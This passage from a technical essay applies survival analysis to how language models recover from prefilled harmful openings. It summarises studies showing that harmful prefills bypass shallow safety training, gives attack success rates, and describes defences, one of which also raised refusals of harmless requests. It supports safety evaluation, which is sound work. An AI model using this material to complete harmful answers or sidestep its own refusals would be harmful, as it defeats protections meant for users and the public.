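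Software can find the reset token without a judge and locate it exactly. With an open model, an evaluator can also read the probability of a reset at every step. Until the model resets, this probability is the hazard of a reset for that particular text, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate it from many runs.

A reset is not always a recovery. The Llama model reset on 49.9% of the safety test prompts, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes did so when the text was still safe. In one example, it reset after writing only "Sure". Such cases have no recovery time to measure because the harmful text never began.

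The response after a reset can also be harmful, so a judge still has to check it. Under one type of attack, the model reset in 84.5% of runs, but 37.0% of runs still produced harmful content. Only 15.5% of runs had no reset, so at least 21.5% must have reset and then given a harmful answer.

Sel and colleagues use a more detailed signal, which gives the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. It therefore marks where the harmful passage ends and where the model estimates it began. Their training penalises unnecessary deletions, which should reduce false signals. But both methods change how a model recovers, so the recovery times measured with them don't apply to models without this training.

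For other models, the easiest option is to search for phrases that signal a change of course. In the mathematics study, Theron searched for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate", then checked 100 matches by hand. In 94, the model was correcting or rechecking its work. Most of the others were ordinary phrases such as "let me rewrite the equation". The search's precision was therefore 94%, but this figure does not measure how many corrections the search missed. A missed correction would make a model look slower to recover, or less likely to.

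A model can also reconsider without recovering. When Theron marked a wrong step as doubtful and told Llama-3.1-8B to recheck doubtful work, 92.3% of the model's continuations contained one of the phrases, but only 32.5% reached the right answer. A phrase search for safe recovery would need its own audit for false matches and missed recoveries, and a judge would still have to confirm that the harmful content stopped.

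## When do models recover, according to the experiments?

As of December 2026, no experiment on harmful openings appears to report the token at which each recovery begins, so estimates of the hazard of safe recovery have to rely on less direct evidence. Some researchers have measured refusal after openings of several lengths, while others have reported a single rate or recorded what happens inside the model. Experiments with harmless disturbances provide some of the missing evidence.

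### Why safety training fades after the first few tokens

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models, which have learned to predict text but not to refuse. Safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response, leaving those of later tokens close to the base model's. Researchers call this *shallow alignment*. It helps explain why supplied openings are so effective, since the model continues from a point after the tokens where training made a refusal likely.

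Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the trained model's probability distributions differed from its base model's. On harmful requests, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives an explanation from the training objective. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training. In Young's version, training minimises

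λ × E[Harm(*y*)] + KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

where Harm(*y*) is a score for the complete response *y*, *P* is the model, *P*₀ is the base model and λ sets how much harm counts. Let *qₜ* be the expected harm score given the first *t* tokens. Young proves that the harm term's training signal at token *t* is the average, over the text before it, of

Cov(*qₜ*, ∇ log *P*(*yₜ* | earlier tokens))

Training can therefore change a token's probability only to the extent that the choice of token affects the expected harm. If the first *k* tokens determine the score, *qₜ* is the same whatever comes next, so every later token gets no training signal.

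Suppose that when asked about the secret party, a model begins half of its responses with "Sure" and gives away the plan in 90% of them. It begins the other half with "Sorry" and gives away the plan in 10%. If the harm score is 1 for giving away the plan and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.25. The first token accounts for 0.16 of that, and all later tokens account for the remaining 0.09. Young shows that a token's share of this variance limits the strength of its training signal.

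Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. This goes further than the theorem, which applies only when the early tokens settle the score. If the score gave credit for stopping halfway, the outcome would stay open for longer and later tokens would receive a signal. All positions also share the same weights, so learning to refuse at the first token can change what the model does at the hundredth. Bach and colleagues measured a low but nonzero divergence of 0.5.

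They instead attribute the decline to later tokens depending on longer chains of context, which weakens the signal whether or not the harm is already settled. If a response becomes harmful only in its last paragraph, Young would expect a strong signal there, while they would expect a weak one. Both accounts lead us to expect a low hazard after a typical harmful opening, but neither includes an estimate of it.

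### Refusal after longer and longer openings

The October 2025 study *Any-Depth Alignment* reports refusal rates after harmful openings of many lengths. The researchers collected harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, cut each one at a chosen length and had other models continue from there. They then searched the first 50 tokens of each continuation for a refusal phrase.

Without an opening, the tested models refused nearly all requests in one standard set. With a 25-token opening, refusal rates fell below 10% for models without additional protection. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, fell more slowly as the opening got longer, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens.

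Each of these figures is a fixed-cutoff rate with a 50-token window. If a share *p* of runs recovers within 50 tokens and few responses end in that time, the average hazard per token is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹ᐟ⁵⁰

A 25% refusal rate over 50 tokens corresponds to a hazard of 0.57% per token. On the same set, Gemma 2 9B refused only 0.4% of the time after 500-token openings, a hazard of 0.008% per token. If that hazard stayed constant, the model would still recover in 21% of runs over another 3,000 tokens. A 50-token rate near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model never recovers.

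Some evidence suggests that the hazard isn't constant across all runs. After openings of 100 to 200 tokens, Claude sometimes went on to write more than 4,000 tokens of harmful text. With a constant hazard of 0.57%, the chance of writing that much without recovering would be about one in ten billion. Either the hazard was much lower for those requests from the start, or it fell as the runs went on, and the published examples can't show which.

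Training can raise the hazard well beyond the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained models on harmful answers with a refusal inserted somewhere in the first hundred tokens. After 500-token harmful openings, a Gemma 2 9B model with this training refused 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of requests, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the ordinary version. But after only 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, its refusal rate with 100-token openings fell from 90% to 10%.

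The study's own defence interrupts the response at regular intervals. At each interruption, software inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, lets the model write up to 20 tokens, and stops the response if they contain a refusal. With this defence, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500-token openings. This shows that the model could still refuse after hundreds of harmful tokens, but it doesn't measure unaided recovery because the software creates the opportunity to refuse.

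Part of that 95% may reflect a general tendency to refuse when interrupted. When *J-Anchor* tested the same defence on Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused 41% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 8%. A second judge found a smaller increase, from 7% to 12%.

### The refusal signal fades first

*J-Anchor*, published in November 2026, measures how strongly the model's internal state during the opening points towards refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and towards words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". It scores both measurements relative to the same model's state on harmless prompts.

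Both signals weakened over the course of the opening. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level seen on harmless prompts, but the harmfulness signal was still above that level and remained detectable while the model wrote. The refusal signal was stronger during the continuation in attacks that failed. The low hazard after a long opening therefore seems to come more from a weakened tendency to refuse than from a failure to detect harm.

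*Any-Depth Alignment* found that harmful and harmless text became easier to tell apart deeper into the response when it measured the model's state at turn markers inserted by the software. At the response's ordinary tokens, the two became harder to tell apart, which is consistent with a weakening harmfulness signal.

*J-Anchor* also gives attack success rates for four models on 313 harmful requests. A classifier decided whether each continuation, capped at 512 tokens, was harmful. The last column shows a second judge's verdicts on the long openings.

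| Model | No opening | One-line opening | 500-token opening | 500-token opening, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 67.7% | 90.7% | 99.4% |

Attacks succeeded more often after the long openings, but those openings also differed in content. The one-line opening was the same for every request and only promised an answer, whereas the long openings were detailed answers written by another model. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of more harmful content.

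These success rates also set only loose limits on recovery. A continuation that gives harmful details and then stops can count as a successful attack, and one that fails may be useless rather than safe. After the long openings, at most about 8% to 10% of runs could have been safe throughout based on the first judge's ratings, but only about 1% based on the second's.

The defence in this study restores the refusal signal whenever it drops below a target based on its level before the opening. When applied only after the 500-token opening had ended, it cut attack success on Qwen3.5 4B from 91.7% to 4.8%, so the model could still recover after a long opening. On Llama 3.1 8B, pushing the internal state in random directions still left attack success at 80.5%, so the direction of the push clearly mattered. But on Gemma 4, random pushes worked almost as well as the defence, so it is less certain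 that the refusal signal was responsible there.

### Recovery from harmless disturbances

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied recovery without harmful text. They asked models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while adding a signal for an unrelated topic to the model's internal state at every token, a technique called activation steering. A judge model then looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored the answers before and after each restart.

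Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 runs. In 3.8%, it restarted and also gave a better answer, which the researchers call endogenous steering resistance. That rate was below 1% for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a restart. The judge didn't count models that returned to the topic without saying so, so these rates are a lower limit on recovery.

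The larger model's restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7% with an added instruction to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. About half of the restarts led to a better answer, with or without the instruction. The instruction seems to have made the model try to correct itself more often without making each attempt more successful. A higher total rate doesn't by itself show whether the model restarted earlier, restarted more often later on, or both.

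In another experiment, McKenzie and colleagues took beginnings of four different lengths from off-topic responses and let the same model continue from them without steering. This is close to supplying a harmful opening, except that the text is harmless.

| Length of off-topic opening | Runs | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 500 characters | 200 | 7.0% |
| 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% |
| 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% |
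| 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% |

The openings were about 125 to 500 tokens long, assuming around four characters per token. The restart rate didn't fall steadily as openings got longer, and the difference between the shortest and longest openings could be due to chance. Unlike the 50-token rates for harmful openings, these rates include restarts anywhere in the continuation.

The choice of questions affects these results. The researchers needed off-topic openings of up to 2,000 characters, so they left out questions on which the steered model corrected itself early. The true rates over all questions may be higher, and the questions behind the 109 longest openings may differ from the rest. Elsewhere in the study, they had a model mark where the correction began in 146 successful runs. They used these positions to line up internal signals and did not report how long the corrections took.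 Those times would also have covered only runs that recovered.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested recovery in mathematics in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They took the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and let the tested model finish. They used openings written by the tested model and openings written by a different model. The table gives the share of correct final answers on a set of school mathematics problems.

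| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |

The results give one recovery rate per model for each type of opening, measured at a single length, so they don't show when models recover. They do show that QwQ recovered from errors far more often when it had written the surrounding text itself. Silver and colleagues suggest that its tendency to check its work depends on the style of the text it is continuing. Something similar could happen with harmful openings, which usually come from a different model. Recovery rates measured with those openings would then be misleading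 for harmful text that a model begins itself.

Recovery was also relatively more common in harder mathematics. After an error in its own opening, Llama 3.3 70B kept 70% of its normal accuracy on competition problems, compared with 45% on school problems. Competition problems may need longer solutions, which would give the model more opportunities to correct the error after the 100-token opening. If so, the final recovery rates could differ even if the hazard per token were the same.

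### What training and intervention change

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* introduces RECAP, which trains reasoning models to recover from bad starts. For half of the safety prompts in training, the model continues flawed reasoning from another model and earns a high reward only if its final answer is good. The supplied reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and too cautious for harmless ones.

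The researchers then tested two models on harmful requests with 200 words of unsafe reasoning already in place. The original models gave safe final answers 45% and 49% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts raised this to 79% and 81%, and RECAP raised it to 99% and 98%. Many more runs recovered after training, but these rates cover the whole response, so we can't tell from them whether recovery also came sooner.

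In a harsher test, the researchers replaced the model's entire reasoning with unsafe text, so it could write only the final answer. The RECAP models still answered safely 98% and 96% of the time, compared with 70% and 73% after ordinary training. A model can therefore recover as it moves from reasoning to answer, without correcting the reasoning. A hazard estimated only within the reasoning would miss these recoveries.

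The closest thing to published event times is this study's record, mentioned earlier, of where RECAP-trained models first questioned the supplied reasoning. More of these points fell in the first quarter of the model's own reasoning than in the last. This doesn't show that the hazard falls, because the record includes only runs in which the model questioned the reasoning at some point. If the model hadn't done so by the start of the last quarter, it must have done so in that quarter, so the hazard calculated from these runs is always 100% there. To estimate the real hazard, we would also need to know in how many runs the model never questioned the reasoning, and when those runs ended.

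Training a model to sound as if it is recovering is easier than training it to recover. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of going off topic and then correcting the mistake. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

SafeThink, the method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, does not retrain the model. A second model scores each reasoning step, and the software replaces any step below a safety threshold with a new one that begins "Wait, think safely". The researchers allowed these interventions only in the first few steps. Three steps or fewer were enough to cut attack success sharply for all three models they examined. Attack success stayed low after the interventions stopped, so relapse seems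 to have been uncommon.

The researchers varied how many early steps were open to intervention but never tested intervening only in later steps, so the results don't show that later intervention would fail. Both defences against long harmful openings worked after 500 tokens, which suggests that later intervention can also succeed.

To test whether the models could recover unaided, the researchers sampled up to 20 possible next steps after unsafe reasoning and kept the safest. Even that step scored below the safety threshold, which they interpret as a near-zero chance of a safe step. That conclusion is too strong for a single piece of reasoning, because 20 unsafe samples in a row are consistent with a chance of a safe step as high as 14%. At that rate, 78% of runs would recover within ten steps. The pattern held for three models, which makes a low chance of recovery at each step more plausible,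 but counting the safe samples for each request would give a much better estimate than the best score does.

### Does the hazard fall with depth?

Depth can mean the length *d* of the opening or the number of tokens *t* since it ended, and the hazard of recovery, *h*(*t* | *d*), may depend on both.

For longer openings, the best evidence is the steep decline reported in *Any-Depth Alignment*. The paper gives every request an opening of every length, whether or not the model would have recovered earlier. The decline therefore can't result from fast-recovering runs leaving early, which can make the hazard fall within one set of runs.

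But the decline isn't universal. In C2-Eval, correction rates fell with longer openings for some models and fell then rose for others, while Llama3-Instruct stayed near 96% on average for openings of up to 80 tokens. Restart rates after off-topic openings don't decline steadily either. The openings in C2-Eval came from different models and were much shorter, so an opening's content and style may matter as much as its length. Harmful answers also tend to move from general remarks to specific instructions, so changing the cutoff point changes both the length and the content.

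Much less is known about how the hazard changes with time after an opening of fixed length. C2-Eval's comparison of 32-token and 256-token windows suggests that two older models still recovered after token 32, but it doesn't show when. The hazard could have peaked at token 40 or stayed level to token 256. Refusals tend to begin after a sentence ends, so the hazard probably also rises and falls over short stretches of text.

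We can't build a recovery curve from the rates at different opening lengths without assuming what the hazard depends on. Suppose that 20% of runs recover within 50 tokens after a 100-token opening, and 10% within 50 tokens after a 150-token opening. If the hazard depended only on position in the response, 80% of runs with the 100-token opening would not have recovered by position 150, and 90% of those would still not have recovered by position 200, so 28% would have recovered within 100 tokens. If the hazard instead depended only on the length of the opening and stayed constant afterwards, the figure would be 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

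Either figure, 28% or 36%, could be wrong. At position 150, a run with a 100-token opening has already written 50 tokens itself without recovering, while a run with a 150-token opening has yet to write any. QwQ's results suggest that who wrote the text can matter a great deal. In the steering study, text that followed a natural restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text that followed an equally long on-topic opening from the researchers. The most direct way to choose between the two figures is to follow the runs with 100-token openings for another 50 tokens.

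## Can late recoveries be predicted from short runs?

Suppose an evaluator has watched every run for 200 tokens and wants to know how many would have recovered by token 1,000. The recovery rate at 200 tokens isn't enough to determine this, as two invented models show. For simplicity, neither model ever completes a harmful answer, so each run continues until it recovers.

Model A has a 0.35% chance of recovering at each token, so half of its remaining runs recover every 200 tokens. In model B, half of the runs never recover, and the other half recover with a half-life of 30 tokens.

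| Tokens after the opening | Model A, recovered | Model B, recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 29% | 45% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50% |

A test with a 200-token cutoff gives both models about the same score. But an evaluator who recorded when each recovery happened could use the same runs to tell the models apart. With 100 runs per model, the 15-point difference at token 30 has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

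In model B, the overall hazard falls even though no individual run's hazard does, as in the earlier example with two kinds of request. The overall hazard drops from 1.1% per token at the start to 0.02% by token 200, because nearly all the runs that can recover have done so by then.

Running each request 20 times can show where the split in model B comes from. If the split is between requests, nearly all 20 runs will recover for some requests and none will for others. If it arises by chance within each request, about 10 of the 20 runs will recover for each request. The overall recovery curve is the same in both cases.

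### The same data with different tails

The full curve shows that model B is not like model A, but it doesn't show what happens after token 200. A model C could behave exactly like model A up to token 200 and then have no further recoveries. Runs that stop at token 200 look the same for A and C, so any estimation method will give the same answer for both, on average. The correct answers for token 1,000 are 97% for A and 50% for C. The method must therefore be wrong by at least 23 points, on average, for one of the two models, and more runs of the same length won't reduce that error. To predict late recoveries, the evaluator has to assume something that rules out A or C.

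A recovery curve that has flattened doesn't rule out later recoveries either. The reasoning models trained with RECAP could recover as they moved from reasoning to the answer. Such a model's curve might stay flat through thousands of tokens of reasoning and then jump.

### Extending a fitted curve

The usual way to predict beyond the data is *parametric extrapolation*. The analyst picks a formula with a few adjustable numbers, fits it to the observed part of the curve and extends it. A constant hazard is the simplest choice. The Weibull curve is more flexible:

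*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t* / *b*)ᵏ]

Here *b* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is less than 1.

A Weibull curve that matches model B at tokens 30 and 200 has a *k* of about 0.46. It predicts that all runs will eventually recover and that 76% will have done so by token 1,000, when the true figure is 50%. The curve is already off within the window, giving 39% at token 100 when the true rate is 45%. With 100 runs, though, the standard error there is 5 points, so an evaluator could easily miss the discrepancy. For model C, an evaluator would see no discrepancy, because a constant hazard fits its first 200 tokens perfectly.

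Jiang and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their mathematics study by making predictions only for token limits within the 4,096 tokens they observed. They use long runs to predict what would happen with a shorter limit, which is much safer than the reverse.

### A share that never recovers

A *mixture cure model* allows for a group that never has the event. If *p* is the share of runs that can recover and *Sᵤ*(*t*) is the share of those that have not yet done so, then

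*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *Sᵤ*(*t*)

Model B has this form, with a *p* of one half. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces the standard version to papers by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. The name comes from cancer research, where patients who never relapse are considered cured. It is misleading here because the "cured" runs are the ones that never recover.

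Saying that a run can never recover may be an exaggeration, since ordinary random sampling usually leaves a small chance of an apology. Medicine has a similar problem when the event is death. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that the cured share is then best understood as the people whose hazard becomes negligible after long enough follow-up. They add that a cure model describes proportions in a population and isn't a tool for classifying individuals.

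The cured share is hard to estimate before the curve levels off because, early on, a small group that recovers quickly looks much like a large group that recovers slowly. If a share *p* of runs can recover, each with a constant hazard *λ*, the share recovered after a small number of tokens *t* is roughly *p* × *λ* × *t*, so early data determine only the product of *p* and *λ*.

Suppose runs are cut off at 100 tokens. Model A, which eventually recovers in every run, has recovered in 16% of runs by token 50 and 29% by token 100. A second model can recover in only half its runs, and those recoveries have a half-life of 79 tokens. It has recovered in 18% of all its runs by token 50 and 29% by token 100. With 200 runs, the standard error at token 50 is 2.6 points, which is more than the gap between the models. By token 400 they would be easy to distinguish, because Model A would have recovered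 in 75% of runs and the second model in about 49%.

Statisticians therefore ask for *sufficient follow-up*. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues define this strictly: observation must continue past the time by which everyone who can have the event would have had it. Otherwise, a case that is still event-free at the end could belong to either group, and the data can't show which. Model B would fail this test for any finite window, because a constant hazard always leaves a few runs that could still recover. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) calls the strict definition unrealistic for this kind of reason.

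A more practical check is RECeUS, a method by Selukar and Othus that the tutorial describes. It first compares cure models with ordinary ones, and continues only if a cure model fits better after a penalty for its extra parameters. It then estimates *Sᵤ*(*τ*) / *S*(*τ*), where *τ* is the end of follow-up. The cure model passes if this ratio is below 5% and the cured share is above 2.5%. For model B, the true ratio is 18% at token 100, 6% at token 150 and 2% at token 200, so only the 200-token window would be long enough. But the ratio comes from the fitted model, so it can't detect recoveries that begin only after the window closes.

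Judging the curve by eye is riskier. *Testing for sufficient follow-up* warns that a long plateau on a Kaplan-Meier curve can be ambiguous and lead researchers to overestimate the cured share. For language models, where the event is recovery, this would mean underestimating how many runs eventually recover. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues suggest checking whether events become less frequent near the end of follow-up. The size of the curve's steps can mislead, because each event produces a larger step when few cases remain under observation.

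Their main example is a leukaemia trial with about seven years of follow-up. The full curve is flat for more than a year before it ends, but when they keep only the first year of data, the curve is still falling at the cutoff. They also cite a study of six cancer trials, each analysed at two follow-up times. Early estimates of average survival from cure models sometimes differed meaningfully from later ones, in an unpredictable direction. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a short window by assuming that the estimate is always too low or always too high.

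### Limits that need no assumption

Real runs can also complete a harmful answer, and this makes late recovery easier to bound. In the recoded example of ten runs, 50% had recovered by token 200, 20% had completed harmfully and 30% were unfinished. By the same reasoning that bounded the surprise-party example, the eventual rate lies between 50% and 80%. In general,

recovered by *m* ≤ ever recovers ≤ recovered by *m* + unfinished at *m*

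These limits hold whatever the hazard is after the window closes. The distance between them equals the share of unfinished runs, so a longer window narrows the range. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, allowing for sampling error at each end widens the range slightly, to about 47–82%.

An evaluator can narrow the range with a mild, clearly stated assumption. Of the 70 runs that ended within the window, 50 (71%) recovered. If the unfinished runs are no more likely to recover than these, the upper limit falls from 80% to 71%. The assumption seems plausible if recoveries tend to happen early, but it would be wrong for a model that tends to recover late.

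### Resuming a random sample

Collecting a little more data is usually better than predicting late recoveries from short runs. Suppose 1,000 runs produce 500 recoveries, 200 harmful completions and 300 unfinished runs. The evaluator chooses 60 of the 300 at random and lets them continue until they recover or finish. If 18 recover and 42 complete their harmful answers, the estimated recovery rate among the unfinished runs is 30%. That adds an estimated 90 recoveries, so the overall estimate is (500 + 90) / 1,000, or 59%.

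If the runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 55% to 63%. Resuming all 300 would have narrowed it only slightly, to 56% to 62%. If each resumed run needs up to 800 more tokens, the sample uses at most 48,000 tokens, while resuming every run could use 240,000.

Some resumed runs may reach a second cap. If 18 of the 60 recover, 36 complete harmfully and 6 are still unfinished, the same reasoning as before puts the eventual recovery rate between 59% and 62%, apart from sampling error. The range is now 3 points wide instead of 30.

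The sample has to be random because the runs that look most interesting are rarely typical. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests the advice that language models give patients about how urgently to seek care, selects runs differently. It limited its main runs to 300 tokens and searched for answers that were wrong, recommended too little urgency and appeared to be cut off. It found 539 among 5,918 outputs (9.1%) and advises rerunning these first with a longer limit. This is a sensible way to find out whether the limit caused particular errors, but it can't give the error rate for all the cut-off answers because the search leaves out those that were already right.

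An evaluator can still favour certain runs when choosing which to resume if every unfinished run has a known chance of being chosen. Suppose 50 of the 300 unfinished runs have begun to hedge. The evaluator resumes 30 of these, and 24 recover. The evaluator also resumes 30 of the other 250, and 6 recover. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 40 + 50 = 90 recoveries, and the overall estimate is again 59%. Pooling the 60 resumed runs without scaling would give a 50% recovery rate for the unfinished runs and an overall estimate of 65%.

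### What to save

A resumed run is useful only if it continues as the original would have. The evaluator needs to save the following:

- the exact tokens of the prompt, the harmful opening and the response so far, including the markers between turns
- the model version and its numerical precision
- the sampling settings, any rules for stopping, and any filters or added instructions
- the reason the run stopped and how many tokens it had generated

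Saving tokens is safer than saving text, because the software may split the same text into different tokens when reading it back. Saving the random seed is less important, because any continuation drawn from the same probabilities can be used to estimate a rate.

Jiang and colleagues document most of these details for their mathematics experiment. When they use 4,096-token runs to evaluate shorter limits, they also assume that changing the limit doesn't change the text the model writes before reaching it, given the same prompt and sampling settings. This assumption would fail if the prompt included the token limit. Their records also don't show whether a response that reached the limit finished there or was cut off, so the reason for stopping belongs on the list.

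The model must also continue within the same turn, not in reply to a new user message such as "please continue". The defence in *Any-Depth Alignment* works by inserting turn markers, so a new turn could cause recoveries that would not have happened in the original response. Some commercial services don't let users continue a partial response, and providers retire old models, so an evaluator should check that resuming is possible before relying on it.

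### Spending a limited budget

Researchers, mostly at the Technion in Israel, have studied how to divide a limited budget among runs that may be cut off before the event of interest occurs. They count the responses, turns or steps until events other than recovery, such as an unsafe response or a completed task, but parts of their method could apply to recovery.

Davidov and colleagues count the responses to a prompt until the first unsafe one. If each response independently has a probability *q* of being unsafe, the count *T* has a geometric distribution:

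P(*T* > *k*) = (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If each response independently has the same probability *q* of being harmful, the hazard is constant, as in model A, but per response instead of per token. *q* then determines the whole tail. But *q* may be as low as one in a million, and ten safe responses are far too few to estimate a probability that small. Responses may also depend on one another, for instance when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each failure, and then no single *q* describes them.

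Davidov and colleagues therefore look for a lower bound *L* on *T* instead of estimating *T* itself. *L* depends on the prompt, and *T* should be at least *L* for 90% of new prompts. For a prompt with a known *q* of 0.1%, the 90% bound would be 106 responses, although the average wait is 1,000. A lower bound is a more modest goal, and the evaluator only has to generate responses up to the bound to check it.

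They train a model to predict such bounds from the prompt, then test its predictions on separate prompts and adjust them until the estimated share of early failures is at most 10%. For each of these separate prompts, the software either generates responses up to the predicted bound, subject to a maximum, or generates none. A prompt with a one-in-four chance of being selected for generation counts four times if it is selected.

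Davidov and colleagues choose the selection probabilities to make the average weight as small as possible for a given expected amount of computation. Each probability below the limit of 1 is proportional to 1/√*L*, so a prompt with a bound four times as long has half the chance of selection. A simpler rule that they tested makes the probability proportional to 1/*L*, which would cut the chance to a quarter and give the few long cases very large weights.

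The experiment used 99,442 sentences from a dataset about toxic language. A small Llama model wrote the second half of each sentence, producing about 30 million responses in total, and a classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. Before calibration, the predicted bounds were too cautious. A naive scheme that ignored the prompt when setting budgets gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. The optimised method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget, and its bounds became more informative as the budget grew.

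The mathematical guarantee is looser than these results because it allows coverage to fall short of 90% by an amount that grows with the largest weight. With 20,000 test prompts and a largest weight of 10, the informal version of the theorem allows a shortfall of about 18 percentage points at 95% confidence. The guarantee also applies on average over prompts, so it may not hold for a group of prompts chosen because their bounds look unusually low or high. Davidov and colleagues also treated the classifier's labels as correct.

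Feldman and Romano, two members of the same group, moved from responses to conversations in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026). Their method, DAPRO, allocates a budget across multi-turn conversations. The event is a jailbreak, in which an attacker gets the model to break its safety rules.

For failures, lower bounds are useful because developers can use them to estimate how long a model is likely to stay safe. For recovery, an upper bound is more reassuring, such as "90% of runs recover within *U* tokens", but it is much harder to establish from short runs. For model A, a 90% lower bound is 30 tokens, so a 32-token window is enough to check it. The 90% upper bound is 664 tokens, and checking it requires at least some runs of that length. Model B has no finite 90% upper bound because half of its runs never recover.

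Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) estimate upper bounds in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, where the event is an AI agent successfully completing a task. Their PROBE method is the closest published parallel to resuming a random sample of stopped runs. If a user stops an agent early, the system can continue the run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. Its budget doesn't allow it to continue every run, so it continues some at random and gives them more weight. In tests on software engineering and document retrieval, PROBE came close to its 90% target with tighter bounds than a simpler weighted method. However, these experiments started every task from scratch, so they tested how PROBE allocates its budget but did not test resuming stopped runs.

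PROBE also uses predictions in a way that would suit measuring recovery. It fills in a predicted outcome for each run that isn't continued, then uses the continued runs to correct the predictions' average error. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the prediction model is poor, and good predictions make it more precise.

For example, suppose a cure model predicts that 25% of the 300 unfinished runs will recover. The evaluator resumes 60 of them, for which the model's average prediction is 27%, and 30% recover. The predictions for this sample are 3 points too low, so the evaluator raises the estimate for the unfinished runs to 28%. The overall estimate is then 50% + 0.3 × 28%, or about 58%. The model must make its predictions without using the outcomes of the resumed runs, or the correction will understate the model's errors.

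## How should two models' recovery times be compared?

Models A and B, the two invented models that score about the same with a 200-token cutoff, are a useful test of any comparison method. Every 200 tokens, half of A's remaining runs recover, so all of them eventually do. Half of B's runs recover quickly and the rest never recover. The table shows what three common measures would give with a very large number of runs, all observed over the same window.

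| Window (tokens) | Recovered, A | Recovered, B | Hazard ratio, A to B | Restricted mean, A | Restricted mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 45% | 0.55 | 85 | 69 |
| 200 | 50% | 50% | 0.85 | 144 | 121 |
| 300 | 65% | 50% | 1.1 | 187 | 172 |
| 400 | 75% | 50% | 1.4 | 216 | 222 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 50% | 2.3 | 280 | 522 |

A hazard ratio above 1 favours model A, and so does a lower restricted mean recovery time for A than for model B. Both measures favour B in short windows and A in long ones, but the hazard ratio switches to A at a shorter window length. In a 300-token window, the hazard ratio favours A while the restricted mean still favours B.

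### The log-rank test and the hazard ratio

The log-rank test is the most widely used test of whether two survival curves differ. As Clark and colleagues explain, it compares the number of events in each group with the number we would expect if the groups were the same. Suppose 60 of A's runs and 40 of B's are still unrecovered at some token, and 5 of these 100 runs recover there. If the models were equally fast, we would expect 3 of the 5 recoveries to be A's. The test adds up these expected numbers over all tokens and compares the totals with the actual counts.

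*Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* gives an example in which 40 patients died on one treatment, against 51.95 expected, and 50 died on the other, against 38.05 expected. The ratios of observed to expected deaths are 0.77 and 1.31, so the death rate on the first treatment was roughly 0.6 times that on the second.

The test works best when one group has the higher hazard throughout. When the curves cross, early and late differences can cancel. B has more recoveries than expected at first and fewer later, and with a window of about 250 tokens the excess and the shortfall almost exactly cancel. The test would then usually find no significant difference even with thousands of runs, although B is 15 points ahead at token 30 and A is 8 points ahead at token 250.

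Harmful completions also complicate the comparison, because the log-rank test stops counting a run once it completes a harmful answer. The test therefore compares the models' chances of recovering per token, not the shares of runs that recover. In an earlier example, making a model more concise cut its recovery rate from 50% to 25% without changing its chance of recovering per token, so the test would find no difference between the two versions.

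The Cox model puts a number on the difference. It assumes that

*h*(*t* | *x*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx*)

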